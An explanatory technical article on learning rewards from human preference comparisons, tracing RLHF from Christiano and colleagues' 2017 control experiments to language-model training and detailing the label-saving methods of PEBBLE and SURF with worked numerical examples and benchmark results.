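# Label-saving techniques from control preference learning and their limited use in language-model RLHF

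## Learning from comparisons in control and in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody can write the goal as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. The designer has to write a program that computes the reward, which is hard for some tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. RLHF replaces the program with a reward model, a neural network that learns to score behaviour the way people would. It learns from many comparisons in which people choose which of two samples of behaviour they prefer.

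*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and notes that writers still use the two terms almost interchangeably. RLHF is now used mainly in control, meaning simulated robots and video games, and in language models, where it became a usual last stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

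Each pair shown to a judge is a query, and the judge's recorded choice is a preference label. Labeling takes human time, so researchers compare methods by their label budget, the number of labels a method may use. They call a method feedback-efficient if it does well on a small budget. Control researchers have developed four techniques for reducing the number of labels needed. Language-model developers have adopted rather little of this work, although the two fields share their basic method and some founding authors.

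### From comparisons to a reward

In control the judge compares segments, short clips of an agent's states and actions. The reward model gives a number to every step, and the segment's score is the sum. For text, the model gives one score to a whole response. Either way, the link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two items with scores R0 and R1 it gives

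P(1 preferred to 0) = exp(R1) / (exp(R0) + exp(R1)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To train the reward model, researchers compare its predictions with the labels. Write y(1) = 1 and y(0) = 0 if the judge preferred item 1, the reverse if the judge preferred item 0, and one half for each in a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

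loss = −[y(0) log P(0 preferred to 1) + y(1) log P(1 preferred to 0)],

and training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss over all labelled pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of clip 0 the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and those of clip 1 the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The totals are R0 = 1.0 and R1 = 2.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is exp(2.0) / (exp(1.0) + exp(2.0)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the person does prefer clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers clip 0, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and an update that made the two scores equal would reduce it to 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the wrong prediction produces a gradient nearly three times as large as the right one.

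The label does not indicate which of the three steps in a clip the person liked, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping comparisons. The label also does not fix the absolute level of the scores, because adding 5 to both R0 and R1 leaves every number above unchanged. Researchers therefore normalise the learned reward before using it.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined this way of learning a reward with deep reinforcement learning. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy acted in the environment and learned to increase the predicted reward. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second segments and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model trained on all the answers so far. The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer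 a query, and a run with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

On all the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 human labels the agent never learned to clear the first level of Qbert. With the same number of labels on the driving game Enduro, however, it did better than an agent trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function, with 900 queries and less than an hour of work.

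Christiano and colleagues reported that these labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, though the abstract in the conference proceedings gives "about 0.1%". The published Atari settings support the higher figure, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step segments contain at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. At the prices of the time, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

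Some of their additions to the basic method recur in later work. They trained three reward models instead of one, averaged the outputs, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. In the example above, that assumption lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. It also caps every prediction at 0.95, which limits the loss from any one labelling mistake.

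The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of them came from a randomly initialised policy at the start, and the rest arrived during training at a falling rate. When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, the agent performed poorly because it moved on to situations the reward model had not seen. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

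Because the reward model keeps changing, the reward for the same action changes too. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, an on-policy algorithm learns only from samples that the current policy has just produced, while an off-policy algorithm can also learn from samples of earlier or other policies, drawn from a replay buffer (a store of past experience). On-policy training is usually more stable, but it gets less out of each sample and so needs much more fresh experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that this inefficiency also increases the need for human supervision, because training takes longer.

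### Scripted teachers

In most of the control results that follow, researchers test methods quickly by replacing human labellers with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries using the task's true reward. It adds up the reward over each of the two segments and prefers the one with the larger total. The agent never sees this reward, but the experimenters do, so they can measure exactly how well the agent has learned the task. Christiano and colleagues used a scripted teacher alongside their human labellers, and later work made scripted teachers the norm.

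A perfect scripted teacher is an idealisation. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that includes imperfect variants. One answers 10% of queries wrongly, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip queries or declare ties. Two leading algorithms, including PEBBLE, did fairly well when the teacher answered correctly but often did poorly when it could give wrong answers.

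Human labels differ from scripted ones in ways that are hard to predict. In the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were clearly better because the instructions had told people to favour a robot that stood upright. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that several existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks, and warns that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the opposite for one method, whose performance dropped sharply when a scripted teacher replaced the human one. Label counts from a scripted teacher are therefore a fair way to rank methods under the same conditions, but a poor estimate of how many human labels a task would need.

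### The same method applied to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied the approach to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The training procedure took its familiar form in the next two OpenAI papers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a model for general instructions. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them, usually starting from the SFT model's weights. Finally, they train the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm.

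| | Control | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | A randomly initialised network | The SFT model |
| What the judge compares | Two segments, generally from different starting states | Responses to the same prompt |
| One episode | Many actions, each of which changes the state of the environment | One prompt and one response |
| Learned reward | A value for every step | One score for the whole response |
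| Arrival of labels | During training | Mostly in batches between rounds of training |
| Check on drift | New labels on the agent's current behaviour | A penalty for moving away from the SFT model |

Describing a language-model episode as a single move is a simplification, because the model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and PPO treats each token as a step. But the reward model scores only the finished text, so in the usual set-up, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the score arrives at the last token. The InstructGPT paper calls this a "bandit environment", after slot-machine problems in which a player pulls one lever and gets one payout.

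The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log term is the KL divergence. With β at 0.05, one of the values in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a response that has become a thousand times likelier than it was under the SFT model loses about 0.35 from its score.

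According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent, because people judged only style.

Language-model researchers also tried collecting labels during training, with mixed results. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the policy trained on fresh labels 71% of the time over the one trained only on comparisons from the original model. Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. Collecting labels continuously complicates training, and Stiennon and colleagues moved to large batches, retraining their models on everything collected so far. According to the InstructGPT paper, developers can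 repeat the labelling and training steps indefinitely, but most of the paper's own comparisons came from supervised models, and only some from policies already trained with PPO.

There is also a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty itself determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the policy straight from the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, by minimising

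−log σ(β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)]),

where w is the preferred response, l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability.

### Four techniques for using fewer labels

The four label-saving techniques used in control come from two systems, PEBBLE and its successor SURF, and each technique changes a different part of the control loop.

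- Unsupervised pre-exploration, which Lee and colleagues use in PEBBLE, is a stage before any feedback in which the agent earns reward only for reaching varied states.
- Relabelling, also from PEBBLE, recomputes the rewards of all the experience in the replay buffer whenever the reward model changes, so that an off-policy algorithm can go on using it.
- Pseudo-labelling, which *SURF* (2022) adds, lets the reward model in training label pairs that no judge has seen, and keeps only those labels whose predicted probability exceeds a confidence threshold.
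- Temporal cropping, SURF's form of data augmentation, cuts shorter clips out of a labelled pair of segments and keeps the original label.

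## PEBBLE: exploration before feedback and relabelling of stored experience

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel kept Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward from comparisons but replaced their on-policy training, which needs a lot of fresh experience. The agent first explores on its own, before anyone answers a query, so the first clips a judge sees show a range of behaviour. It then learns from stored experience with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The system relabels this experience to keep its rewards up to date.

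The design became a common starting point in control. *SURF* builds on it, and *PRIMT* (2025), which takes feedback from foundation models, uses PEBBLE's training procedure for every method it compares.

### The training loop

PEBBLE works in six steps. The settings below come from B-Pref, where Lee and colleagues retested PEBBLE on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world.

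1. The agent starts with a random policy and spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Each transition (a state, the action taken and the state that followed) goes into the replay buffer.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from the buffer and selects those on which three reward models disagree most. A segment has 50 steps on DMControl and 25 on Meta-world.
3. The judge labels the selected pairs, and the new labels join those from earlier sessions.
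4. The reward models train on all the labels with the cross-entropy loss.
5. The system runs every transition in the buffer through the updated reward models and overwrites its stored reward.
6. The agent goes back to acting in the environment and learning with SAC until the next feedback session.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the label budget runs out, and the agent then keeps training on the last version of the reward. On DMControl, a budget of 1,000 labels is split into ten sessions of 100, with 20,000 steps between sessions for a two-legged walker and 30,000 for a four-legged one. On Meta-world, sessions of 50 or 100 queries take place every 5,000 steps.

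The method for choosing queries in step 2 comes from Christiano and colleagues, who had mixed results with it. It worked better in PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty beat random choice, but choosing pairs to be as different as possible from one another did not. Scheduling more of the queries early or late made little difference on most tasks.

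### Exploration before feedback

An untrained policy moves the robot's joints more or less at random, so two clips of a four-legged robot twitching on the ground differ little in anything a judge cares about. The judge can still pick one, but the choice gives the reward model almost no information about walking, because neither clip shows the robot walking. The agent then trains on a poor reward, produces more poor clips, and uses up many queries before it makes visible progress.

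Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had described this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) and solved it with demonstrations. They trained the agent to imitate a human player before asking for comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games the researchers had picked because exploration is hard in them. But demonstrations require a person who can perform the task, and for a robot with many joints such a person may be expensive or impossible to find. Lee, Smith and Abbeel replaced the demonstrator with an exploration reward, which takes no human time.

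That reward encourages the agent to spread its time over as many different states as possible. The formal measure of spread is the entropy of the states it visits,

H(s) = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is the probability of finding the agent in state s and E is the average over the states it visits. An agent that divides its time equally among four places has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. An agent that never leaves one place has an entropy of zero.

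A robot's state is a list of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so nobody can simply count visits, and p(s) is unknown. PEBBLE estimates it from distances between recorded states. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, set out the reasoning. Take one of n recorded states and measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A sphere with that radius holds about k of the n states, so the density of visits there is roughly k/n divided by the sphere's volume. A distant neighbour means a large sphere and a low density. The entropy estimate averages the negative logarithm of this density over all the recorded states. Since the sphere's volume is a power of its radius, the estimate rises and falls with the sum of the logarithms of the distances, apart from constants. Each state's own term in that sum can therefore serve as its reward:

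r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the states encountered so far. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, because it depends only on the agent's own experience and on nothing about the task.

Suppose each state is a single number, k is 2, and the agent has visited 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The second-nearest neighbour of 0.1 is 0.1 away, which gives a reward of log 0.1 = −2.30. For 2.0 the distance is 1.8, which gives log 1.8 = 0.59, so the agent earns 2.89 more for the isolated state. If it returns to the region around 2.0 several times, the states there gain closer neighbours and the reward falls, which gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere. The logarithm limits the reward for extreme states, because doubling the distance adds 0.69 whether the distance was small or large.

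The measure assumes that the distance between two states reflects how different the situations are. This holds when the state lists joint angles and speeds, as in the inputs Lee and colleagues used throughout B-Pref. But two video frames can differ in thousands of pixels while showing nearly the same situation. Liu and Abbeel, who worked from images, therefore trained a second network to compress each frame and measured distances between the compressed versions. They also averaged the distances to all k neighbours, which they found more stable.

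Their exploration stage was also far longer, at five million steps against PEBBLE's 10,000, which is ten standard-length episodes on DMControl. They wanted an agent that could adapt quickly to any later task, so it had to visit nearly any state that might be rewarded in one. PEBBLE needs only enough variety to make the first comparisons worth judging.

This kind of exploration stops when feedback starts, but some later methods continue exploring. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), RUNE gives the agent an extra reward in states where the reward models disagree, and Proximal Policy Exploration directs the agent to rarely sampled regions close to the current policy's behavior.

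### Relabelling stored experience

SAC learns a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For a stored transition with reward r and next state s′, it computes the target

y = r + γV(s′)

and moves Q(s, a) towards y. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state if the agent follows its current policy from there, including a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values.

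The target does not depend on which policy chose action a. SAC can therefore learn from transitions that much earlier versions of the agent produced, and it can reuse each one many times. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports better sample efficiency than PPO and DDPG, an earlier off-policy algorithm.

Reuse causes trouble when the reward comes from a model that is still learning. The next state in a stored transition remains correct, because the laws of the simulator do not change. The stored reward was only the reward model's opinion on the day. Suppose an early reward model gave a transition 0.2 and the current one, after more labels, gives it −0.5. With a discount of 0.99 and a next-state value of 10, the two targets are

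stale reward: 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1

relabelled reward: −0.5 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.4

Without relabelling, SAC goes on pulling the value of this action up towards 10.1 although the labels now count against it.

Errors in the rewards add up along a path because V(s′) comes from the same procedure, so even a gap of 0.7 can matter when the value is around 10. If every stored reward on a long path were 0.7 too high, the values would settle 0.7 / (1 − 0.99) = 70 too high. For comparison, PEBBLE's reward models can only output rewards between −1 and 1, so no true value can exceed 100, excluding the bonus. Stale rewards are also inconsistent with one another. If the buffer holds many near-identical transitions, half with a reward of 0.2 and half with −0.5, the value settles around 9.75, which is wrong under both reward models.

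On-policy methods avoid outdated rewards by emptying the buffer after every round of training. Lee, Smith and Abbeel keep the buffer and overwrite the rewards. Relabelling requires only a pass through the reward models, with no new labels or simulation. It also makes the exploration stage more useful. Transitions from that stage enter the buffer with rewards for novelty. The first relabelling replaces these with estimates of the task reward, so SAC can learn the task from the exploratory experience.

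Ibarz and colleagues had earlier trained an off-policy agent on a learned reward without storing rewards in the buffer. The current reward model computed them each time the algorithm drew a batch. Both designs give the same up-to-date targets, but PEBBLE evaluates each transition once per feedback session, while the earlier method evaluates it every time it is sampled.

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but doesn't change the weights of the value function. In the example, SAC estimated the next-state value of 10 under earlier rewards, and the estimate needs further training to catch up. Recent work suggests that these outdated weights matter. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo et al.) reports that the networks can overfit to early feedback when queries stay close to the agent's current behaviour.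 Its method resets the reward model and its value function at selected moments during training.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested PEBBLE on DMControl locomotion tasks (a walking two-legged figure, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged robot) and on Meta-world manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They mainly compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 method with PPO as the learning algorithm. They also compared each method with its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward (SAC for PEBBLE and PPO for Preference PPO), which separates the quality of the learned reward from the strength of the algorithm.

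On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Manipulation tasks need far more labels. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues allowed 10,000 or 20,000 queries per Meta-world task. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, one training run would take 8 to 28 hours of continuous human work.

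PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in several ways, so comparing their overall results cannot show which difference matters. An ablation, which adds or removes one ingredient at a time, partly answers this. On Quadruped-walk, a four-legged robot task, with 1,400 queries, relabelling improved performance substantially. Adding exploration before feedback made learning faster and raised the final score further. Lee, Smith and Abbeel attribute this second gain to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which leads to a better learned reward. The ablation covers only one task and one query budget.

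In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues added exploration to every method, including Preference PPO and the SAC and PPO references. Preference PPO explored for 32,000 steps, about three times as long as PEBBLE, but PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with large margins on manipulation tasks. Exploration alone therefore does not explain PEBBLE's advantage, and much of the rest must come from off-policy learning with relabelled rewards. The comparison does not show how much exploration helped Preference PPO, because it did not include a version without exploration.

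Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, studied the switch from exploration to training on the learned reward. At that point, PEBBLE keeps the policy learned during exploration but resets the value function. The new value function learns from a reward model trained on only a few labels, so it guides the policy poorly and can erase what the policy gained from exploring. Cheng and colleagues observed a sharp drop in performance on two locomotion tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong. To prevent this, they train the reward model to imitate the exploration reward before any labels arrive, so that the system can keep the value function too.

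On the two-legged walker with 500 labels, 10% of them wrong, this warm start raised PEBBLE's average return from 749 to 821, a difference well within the spread between runs. Combined with RIME's filter for suspect labels, it raised the return more, from 688 to 909. It made hardly any difference on a button-pressing task with 10,000 labels, which suggests that a good start matters most when labels are scarce.

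The same experiments show more clearly how much PEBBLE depends on correct answers. The table shows its average scores with three scripted teachers.

| Task | Always correct | Favours the end of a clip | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return, maximum 1,000) | 877 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped-walk (return, maximum 1,000) | 620 | 623 | 125 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |
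| Hammer (success rate) | 37% | 48% | 9% |

The falls in the last column are steep even though Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the label budget when a fifth or more of the answers were wrong. The Hammer figures are unreliable because the standard deviation across runs was 45 percentage points with correct labels. PEBBLE was still the most robust of the existing methods they tested. Several later methods that need fewer labels than PEBBLE when the labels are good did worse than it when errors were common.

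On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE scored 620 on average with a teacher who always picked the better clip, 743 with one who declared a tie when two clips were close, and 776 with one who refused to answer when both clips were bad. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues had also found both of these teachers more useful than the perfect one on this task. The runs vary enough that the exact gaps mean little, but the direction fits the argument for exploring first, because a forced choice between two failed attempts at walking is a poor training label even when it is correct by the scripted reward.

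### Trials with human trainers

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also used human labels to teach the agents new behaviours. A one-legged robot learned to backflip and a cart learned to swing its pole in full circles, each from 50 queries, and the four-legged robot learned to wave a chosen front leg from 200. DMControl's own reward for walking had a fault, since an agent trained on it got high scores while moving on one leg. Human labels led the agent to walk on both.

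PEBBLE used 50 queries where Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 for their backflip, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The trainers in the PEBBLE trials were the authors, who knew how the reward model learned and which answers would help it. These behaviours also have no true reward to measure them against, so the evidence is video of the trained agents.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the backflip task with five students from unrelated subjects who had no such knowledge. They told the students only that the agent should do backflips, and collected 100 labels in sessions of ten. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand for the backflip. PEBBLE did much worse on these labels than RIME, which learned to do several backflips in a row.

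If such errors were random, 100 answers would carry only about three bits of information. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits, compared with up to one bit for an answer that is always right. RIME's success suggests that the errors were not random. Many were probably on closely matched pairs or reflected a different idea of a good backflip from the one in the experts' formula. The 50-query result shows what PEBBLE can do with an expert trainer. Ordinary labellers would probably need more queries or a method that tolerates more mistakes.

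### Conditions behind the savings

PEBBLE's gains depend on four features of the control setting. The first is that the agent starts untrained. Without exploration before feedback, the robot merely twitches, and early queries about its behavior are nearly worthless. An agent that already behaves in varied and sensible ways has less to gain from this exploration, as Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations suggest. Language-model training starts from such an agent, the SFT model.

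PEBBLE also depends on cheap simulation, since it needs few labels partly because the agent practises so much between labelling sessions. On Meta-world, collecting 20,000 labels in sessions of 100, with 5,000 steps between sessions, takes a million steps of simulated movement. Lee and colleagues ran each B-Pref experiment on a single consumer graphics card and eight processor cores. On a physical robot, the same practice would take far longer and cause wear, and the robot's time might cost more than the labels.

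Relabelling takes little computation only if the reward network is small. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, each of the three reward models has three layers of 256 units, with about 131,000 weights between those layers. Running a million stored transitions through all three takes roughly 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in seconds. With a reward model of billions of weights, the usual size for text, each pass over a large store of samples takes substantial computation.

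Relabelling helps only algorithms that learn from old samples, as SAC does when it trains its value function. Standard PPO keeps almost no old samples to relabel, so how useful relabelling is for language models depends on how much their training reuses old responses.

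## SURF: pseudo-labels and cropped segments

PEBBLE trains its reward model only on pairs of clips that a judge has labelled. *SURF*, by Park, Seo and colleagues, also trains it on unlabelled behaviour from the replay buffer. SURF keeps PEBBLE's exploration, relabelling and choice of queries, and changes only how the reward model trains. The reward model labels extra pairs from the buffer, and SURF trims the clips in every pair slightly, whether the judge or the model labelled it. Both ideas come from computer vision, where similar methods had reduced the need for labelled images.

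Pseudo-labels and cropped segments can be added to any method that learns a reward from compared segments. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses prior knowledge such as rewards learned from demonstrations, tests its method on top of both PEBBLE and SURF.

### Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold

Unlabelled pairs take almost no effort to produce, because the system can cut any two segments out of the buffer. If overlapping segments count separately, 200 episodes of 1,000 steps contain nearly 18 billion pairs of 60-step segments. SURF draws a small random sample of these pairs in each feedback session, taking ten per labelled pair when the budget is 1,000 labels or more and 100 when it is smaller.

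At each update of the reward model, the system takes a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones. It scores both segments of an unlabelled pair with the current reward model, converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and records the segment with the higher probability as the preferred one. This record is the pseudo-label. It is a plain 0 or 1, even if the probability was only 0.6. To keep out such guesses, the system uses a pair only if the probability exceeds the confidence threshold τ. The loss is

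loss = L(labelled pair, y) + λ · 1[p > τ] · L(unlabelled pair, ŷ),

averaged over the two batches. L is the cross-entropy loss for a single pair, y is the judge's label, ŷ is the pseudo-label, and p is the predicted probability of the segment that ŷ favours. The term 1[p > τ] equals 1 when p exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. When the agent worked from joint angles and similar measurements, Park and colleagues used a λ of 1 on every task. They set τ to 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah-run, and to 0.99 for the other tasks.

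If the reward model's values add up to 12 for one segment and 7 for the other, the difference of 5 gives a probability of exp(5) / (1 + exp(5)) = 0.993, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.99 but not one of 0.999. The table adds two cases. Its last column gives 1 − p, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in scores.

| Difference in summed reward | Probability | Passes 0.99 | Passes 0.999 | Slope of the loss |
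|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | No | No | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | Yes | No | 0.0067 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | Yes | Yes | 0.0009 |

A pair can pass these thresholds with a small average advantage per step. It passes 0.99 when the difference exceeds 4.6, and 0.999 when it exceeds 6.9. Over 60 steps, that is an average of 0.08 or 0.12 per step, while the reward model can produce differences of up to 2 per step. A probability of 0.99 also does not mean that 99% of such pseudo-labels are correct, because it is only the model's own output.

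Earlier work on images typically used a threshold of 0.95. On Walker-walk, Park and colleagues found that results changed little between 0.97 and 0.999 but were worse at 0.95. They suggest that a choice between only two classes calls for a higher threshold. Christiano and colleagues' reward model could not have met SURF's thresholds, because its predictions never exceed 0.95.

SURF sends the judge the pairs on which its three reward models disagree most, as PEBBLE does, and pseudo-labels only pairs with a clear predicted winner. Because pseudo-labels come from the models' own predictions, the judge is still the only outside source of information about the task, and pseudo-labels on easy pairs cannot replace the judge's answers on hard ones. Lee and colleagues found that the uncertain pairs, which gave PEBBLE its best results in B-Pref, also drew more ties when the teacher could declare them.

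### Temporal cropping

The second technique crops both segments in a pair and keeps the pair's original label or pseudo-label. SURF's segments are originally 60 steps long. Each time a pair enters a training batch, the system picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a clip of that length from each segment, choosing each starting point separately at random. One label can produce 1,441 different pairs of clips, though they overlap heavily and carry far less information than 1,441 separate labels would.

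Both clips must have the same length because the Bradley-Terry formula compares their summed rewards. If every step earned a reward of 0.2, a 55-step clip would total 11 and a 45-step clip 9. The predicted probability that the longer clip is preferred would be 0.88, although the behaviour was equally good in both.

The sum also explains why the label should usually survive the cut. Call the preferred segment A and the other one B. Then

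cropped difference = full difference − (reward cut from A − reward cut from B).

Cropping makes the label wrong only if the value of the steps cut from A exceeded the value of those cut from B by more than A's total advantage. When a robot walks steadily in one clip and stumbles throughout the other, every stretch favours the same clip, so cutting a quarter of the steps changes little. An advantage of 5 spread evenly over 60 steps is still 3.75 over 45.

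Cropping is riskier when one moment decides the comparison. If a robot arm gets the window open only in the last ten steps of a clip, a crop can remove the success but keep the label that was based on it. Dense rewards reduce this risk in these experiments because they give credit for partial progress at every step. A language model's reward is usually one score for a whole response, so cropping text needs a different justification.

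On Walker-walk, Park and colleagues tested limits from 2 to 20 steps on how much the crop length could differ from its average. Every setting improved on PEBBLE, and 20 did slightly worse than 10.

### How cropping strengthens a weak training signal

A confident pseudo-label changes the reward model very little if the model trains on the same clips it just scored. In the example with a difference of 5, the slope of the loss is 0.0067. A labelled pair whose clips the model scores equally has a slope of 0.5, about 75 times as large. The threshold guarantees a small slope, since any pair that passes 0.99 has a slope below 0.01, and any that passes 0.999 has a slope below 0.001. A lower threshold would allow larger gradients but would also admit more wrong labels.

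SURF avoids this by computing the pseudo-label from the full 60-step segments and the loss from the cropped ones. Suppose segment B has a predicted reward of 0.1 at every step, for a total of 6. Segment A has 0.5 at each of its first ten steps and 0.12 at each of the other fifty, for a total of 11. A's total is higher by 5, so the pseudo-label favors A. If the crop is 50 steps long and starts at A's eleventh step, the totals become 6 for A and 5 for B. The predicted probability for A falls to 0.73, and the slope rises to 0.27, which is 40 times its value before the crop.

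The update then raises the rewards of A's later steps relative to B's. The preference between the full segments was already settled, but the model had attributed nearly all of A's advantage to the first ten steps. Cropping makes the model spread the credit over the rest of the clip, which is reasonable if A's later steps were better than B's but a mistake if the first ten were the only reason to prefer A.

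Most crops have a smaller effect. When an advantage is spread evenly over the segment, cutting both clips to 45 steps raises the slope from 0.0067 to 0.023.

Despite their small gradients, pseudo-labels improved PEBBLE considerably on Walker-walk with 100 labels, even without cropping. A likely explanation is that the labelled pairs soon produce small gradients too, because a network with over 100,000 weights can quickly learn to predict all 100 comparisons with high probability. SURF also uses the Adam optimiser, which scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so small but consistent gradients from the pseudo-labels can still move the weights.

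Training on pseudo-labels pushes the model further towards what it already predicts. Park and colleagues describe this as a form of entropy minimisation, which trains the model to give clear-cut predictions on unlabelled pairs. It helps when the model is mostly right but reinforces the error when the model is wrong. SURF recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so new answers from the judge can still reverse an early mistake.

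### Results with a teacher that makes no mistakes

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-world manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each and a scripted teacher that always answered correctly. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks. On four of them, it matched SAC trained on the true reward.

The largest reported saving is on Window Open, where SURF reached SAC's level with 400 queries and PEBBLE with 400 was far behind. In the PEBBLE paper, PEBBLE reached that level with 2,500 queries, about six times as many. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 20 to 33 minutes to answer 400 queries and two to three and a half hours to answer 2,500. The factor of six comes from one task, however, and PEBBLE might have needed fewer than 2,500 queries.

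The main test of SURF's separate parts used Walker-walk with 100 queries. Pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and the combination did best. The same pattern held on Window Open with 400 queries and on Hammer with 10,000. When Park and colleagues varied the Walker-walk budget, SURF did better than PEBBLE at 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. One would expect this from a label-saving method, since pseudo-labels add less when the reward model already has many answered queries to train on.

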